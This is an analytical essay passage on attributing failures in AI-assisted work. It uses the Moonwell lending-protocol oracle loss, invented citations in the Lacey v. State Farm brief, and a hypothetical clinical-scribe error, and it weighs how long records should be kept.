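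Automated traders quickly repaid small sums and took 1,096 cbETH from borrowers. Other users borrowed cbETH against almost no security. Moonwell's risk manager cut the borrowing limit within four minutes, but correcting the price required five days of voting and waiting, and liquidations continued. Unpaid loans reached $1.78 million.

The faulty setting came from pull request 578, which had a commit message naming Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. After the security auditor Pashov pointed this out, many people blamed the loss on "vibe coding", which means accepting a model's code with little or no reading. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, cites the co-author credit in explaining why the case qualifies.

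But the trailer doesn't show that Claude wrote the faulty setting. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous account, lists Claude's contributions as correcting a check on signed numbers, avoiding a duplicate deployment, removing an unused import and adding a test that prices are above zero. Omitting the multiplication isn't on that list, yet Rekt concludes that "the AI made the error".

Rekt's list supports a milder criticism. Since $1.12 is above zero, the test that Claude added would have passed. A test that compared the price with a plausible range would have failed and could have stopped the release.

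Several checks could have caught the error. Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments, human reviewers approved the pull request, and 99.1% of the votes favoured the release. Protos also reported that the contributor's GitHub profile showed more than 1,000 commits in a week. That is about one every ten minutes, day and night, so the contributor can hardly have read each one closely.

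Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy argued that an automated price check would have caught this kind of error whether a person or a model had written the code. Ohtamaa also gave the pull request to Claude and asked which oracle address was incorrect, but this isn't a fair test of the original review because the question revealed that an address was wrong. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that Pashov later softened the criticism of Claude and said that even senior developers could have made the mistake.

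Moonwell had also lost $1.7 million in October 2025 and $3.7 million in November after other pricing failures. Rekt points out that a basic check on implausible prices should have stopped all three losses. Missing safeguards are therefore a better explanation than who wrote the code, though Claude may still have contributed.

The public evidence identifies the wrong price and the pull request, but not who chose the price source, which a line-level log could show. The contributor's prompts, which neither Protos nor Rekt reports, might show whether Claude had been told that the number was a ratio and not a price in dollars. The answer would make little difference to the 181 affected users, because the compensation plan described by The Cryptonomist (2026) draws on Moonwell's own treasury and future income.

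### How an AI outline passed between two law firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case in California, the federal court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle part of the case on its behalf. In April 2025 he had to decide whether State Farm could withhold certain documents, and he asked both sides for briefs. Wilner's order (C.D. Cal., 2025) and the lawyers' sworn statements show how invented citations got into one of the briefs.

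Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff. On 9 April Trent Copeland of Ellis George emailed an outline to colleagues at K&L Gates. He had researched it with CoCounsel, Google Gemini and Westlaw's AI tool while busy preparing for a trial, but he didn't tell them he had used AI. A K&L Gates associate turned the outline into a brief, checking the cases he had found himself but assuming someone had already checked Copeland's. Copeland assumed the people drafting the brief would check his cases.

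Ellis George filed the brief on 14 April. Wilner found the argument persuasive enough to look up the cases, but he couldn't find one called *Booth v. Allstate*. A long quotation attributed to another case, which did exist, wasn't in the published decision. He emailed the lawyers about both problems.

That evening they filed a corrected version. The associate's email said the two references had been "inadvertently included". About half a dozen errors from the AI research remained. Nobody mentioned AI, and Wilner learned of its use only after ordering the lawyers to explain themselves under oath. He found that about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way and that at least two of the cases didn't exist.

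The lawyers had corrected the two errors that Wilner reported but had not asked whether the same source had produced others. A K&L Gates partner thought that formatting and filing problems were the likely cause. If he had known about the AI research, he would have had a good reason to check every citation in the outline. But Copeland did know about it, and he supplied the two replacements without checking the rest.

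K&L Gates also blocked AI research tools for lawyers who hadn't completed training on them, and its two lawyers had no access. But that rule couldn't stop AI-generated text from arriving by email from another firm. Copeland could have taken a few seconds to add a sentence at the top of the outline naming the AI tools used for it.

Even with sworn statements, the investigation didn't establish whether a model had introduced the errors. Copeland wrote that it was "unclear" whether a research tool had produced false information or he had made mistakes when transcribing it. The lawyers submitted the outline, but the appendix to Wilner's order doesn't list the tools' original answers. Without those, an outsider can't tell which of the three tools invented *Booth*, if any single one did.

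Wilner nevertheless identified the use of AI tools as the source of the problem. That is very likely true of the invented cases, since a transcription error rarely creates a plausible case with a matching quotation. It is less certain for the smaller mistakes. Some of the ten entries in the lawyers' list of corrections concern only a page number or misplaced quotation marks, and lawyers made such errors long before language models existed.

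Wilner called the episode a "collective debacle". He faulted the undisclosed use of AI, the failure to check the citations and, perhaps most seriously, the second filing. He refused to consider the briefs, denied the requests for documents and ordered the firms to pay $31,100, partly to deter others. He did not penalize individual lawyers. Capriel's *State Farm Attys Admit Filing Motions Full Of AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a law firm representing State Farm admitted in August 2026 that its own motions cited nonexistent cases.

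### A clinical note without its recording

Anyone can search for the case *Booth v. Allstate* and find that it doesn't exist. A statement about what a patient said in a consulting room is much harder to check, because only a recording preserves the patient's words.

In the earlier clinical example, the signed note states that the patient "denies chest pain when climbing stairs at home". Two months later, the patient has a heart attack and insists that they had told the clinician about the pain. Suppose the model's draft correctly recorded the pain and the clinician changed it by mistake. An investigator could establish this only if the hospital had kept the right records.

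| What survives | What an investigator can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Signed note | Who approved "denies" | Who wrote it and what the patient said |
| Signed note and draft | The clinician replaced "reports" | What the patient said |
| Signed note and recording | The patient reported pain | Whether the model or the clinician wrote "denies" |
| Signed note, draft and recording | The clinician reversed a correct statement | Why |

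When the draft itself is wrong, reviewers need the transcript to find which step caused the error. If the patient says "I do get chest pain" and the transcript has "I don't get chest pain", speech recognition caused it. If the transcript is right, the error came from the model that wrote the summary. A hospital that kept only the recording and the signed note couldn't tell whether an error came from speech recognition, the model or the clinician's edit.

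Running the scribe on the recording again wouldn't recover a deleted draft. Models usually choose words partly at random, and the vendor may have changed the model since the visit. A new draft could show that the software can make the mistake, but not that it did so that day.

Even a complete set of records can leave gaps. The patient may have corrected the statement after the clinician stopped recording, or nodded in answer to a question. The clinician might remember this, but memories of a routine visit fade quickly, and a malpractice claim can arrive years later. If the recording is gone by then, the dispute may have to be decided by weighing the patient's account against the signed note.

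Deletion also makes it harder to find other affected patients. If one version of a scribe tends to drop the word "not", the hospital would want to check every note that version drafted. That requires each note's version number, along with the drafts and recordings to compare. The hospital can't tell from one signed note with a wrong sentence that hundreds of others may have the same fault.

### What it costs to keep everything

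A recording captures much more than the note needs, such as a relative's illness or a remark about an employer. If the hospital keeps it for years, a security breach would expose all of that. Some patients may therefore refuse to be recorded, and others may say less.

Tracybot stores developers' conversations with coding agents in the project's Git repository, so any password in them reaches everyone who copies the repository. Removing the password later means rewriting the history that the record was supposed to preserve. A detailed log also lets a manager monitor how fast each person works, which gives employees a reason to avoid the tool.

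US courts disagree about when prompts and abandoned drafts are confidential, so a law firm that keeps them may have to hand them to an opponent. In *Lacey*, the lawyers gave Wilner an outline they would normally have kept private. Disclosing it helped their credibility, but they had little choice by then.

In the US, an organisation that reasonably expects a lawsuit must generally preserve relevant evidence, and a court can penalise it for destroying any. A routine deletion schedule, set in advance and suspended when a claim is likely, is much easier to defend than deciding case by case what to delete. Keeping more records also means lawyers must read more before disclosure.

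The records differ enough to justify different retention periods. A clinical draft mostly repeats the signed note, although it may contain private remarks that the clinician removed. There is a good case for keeping it, with restricted access, for as long as the note. A recording is more intrusive, so a shorter period seems reasonable, even though some claims will arrive after the recording has been deleted. The hospital could delete the recording but keep its hash, which would show whether a copy found elsewhere is identical to the original. Nobody could recover the conversation from the hash.

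For code, teams should also check how long the hosting service keeps its logs, which may be the only record of who uploaded or merged a change. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, a guide by the security company Wiz found gaps in the logs of GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and Azure DevOps, and lists what teams need to switch on before an incident.

### Whether the origin explains the failure

Investigators will often trace a faulty line to a model simply because models write so many lines. AI wrote about 69% of Google's new code in March 2026, for example. If those lines were as likely to fail as the ones people wrote, about 69% of the failures in that code would trace back to AI.

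A model may also introduce an error by doing exactly what someone asked. Suppose the developer, instead of editing line 4 by hand, had told the agent to skip items "with a quantity of one or less". The agent would have written the same faulty condition, and even a perfect line-level log would list the agent as its author. A person given that instruction would probably have made the same change. Only the prompt shows that the mistake began with the developer, although arguably a good assistant should have questioned the instruction.

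Jarmak reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioners' records on coding agents and concluded that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system, for example in the tests or the information the agent received. Jarmak recommends a counterfactual test of whether changing a suspected cause would have prevented the failure.

By this test, the AI origin explains much more in *Lacey* than in Moonwell. If a person had written all of Moonwell's code, the multiplication could easily still have been missing, and a check for implausible prices would have caught the error either way. In *Lacey*, a lawyer who had read the cases would almost certainly not have invented *Booth*, though checking the citations would also have prevented the false filing.

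When someone has approved a faulty line, the team has two steps to investigate, the writing and the review. It might respond to a problem in the writing by changing its instructions to the model, and to a problem in the review by adding a test or giving reviewers more time. An approval means little if the reviewer had no realistic chance of finding the error. Most of Moonwell's voters probably couldn't have spotted a missing multiplication in the code, but the lawyers in *Lacey* could have found the errors just by looking up the cases.

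Knowing the origin of faulty code may be more useful for finding similar faults than for assigning blame. Zhao notes that millions of developers use the same models, so the same bug can appear in many unrelated projects. When investigators find a flaw in one agent's code, they can search that agent's other code for the same pattern, including code that has not yet caused harm, but attackers can run the same search.
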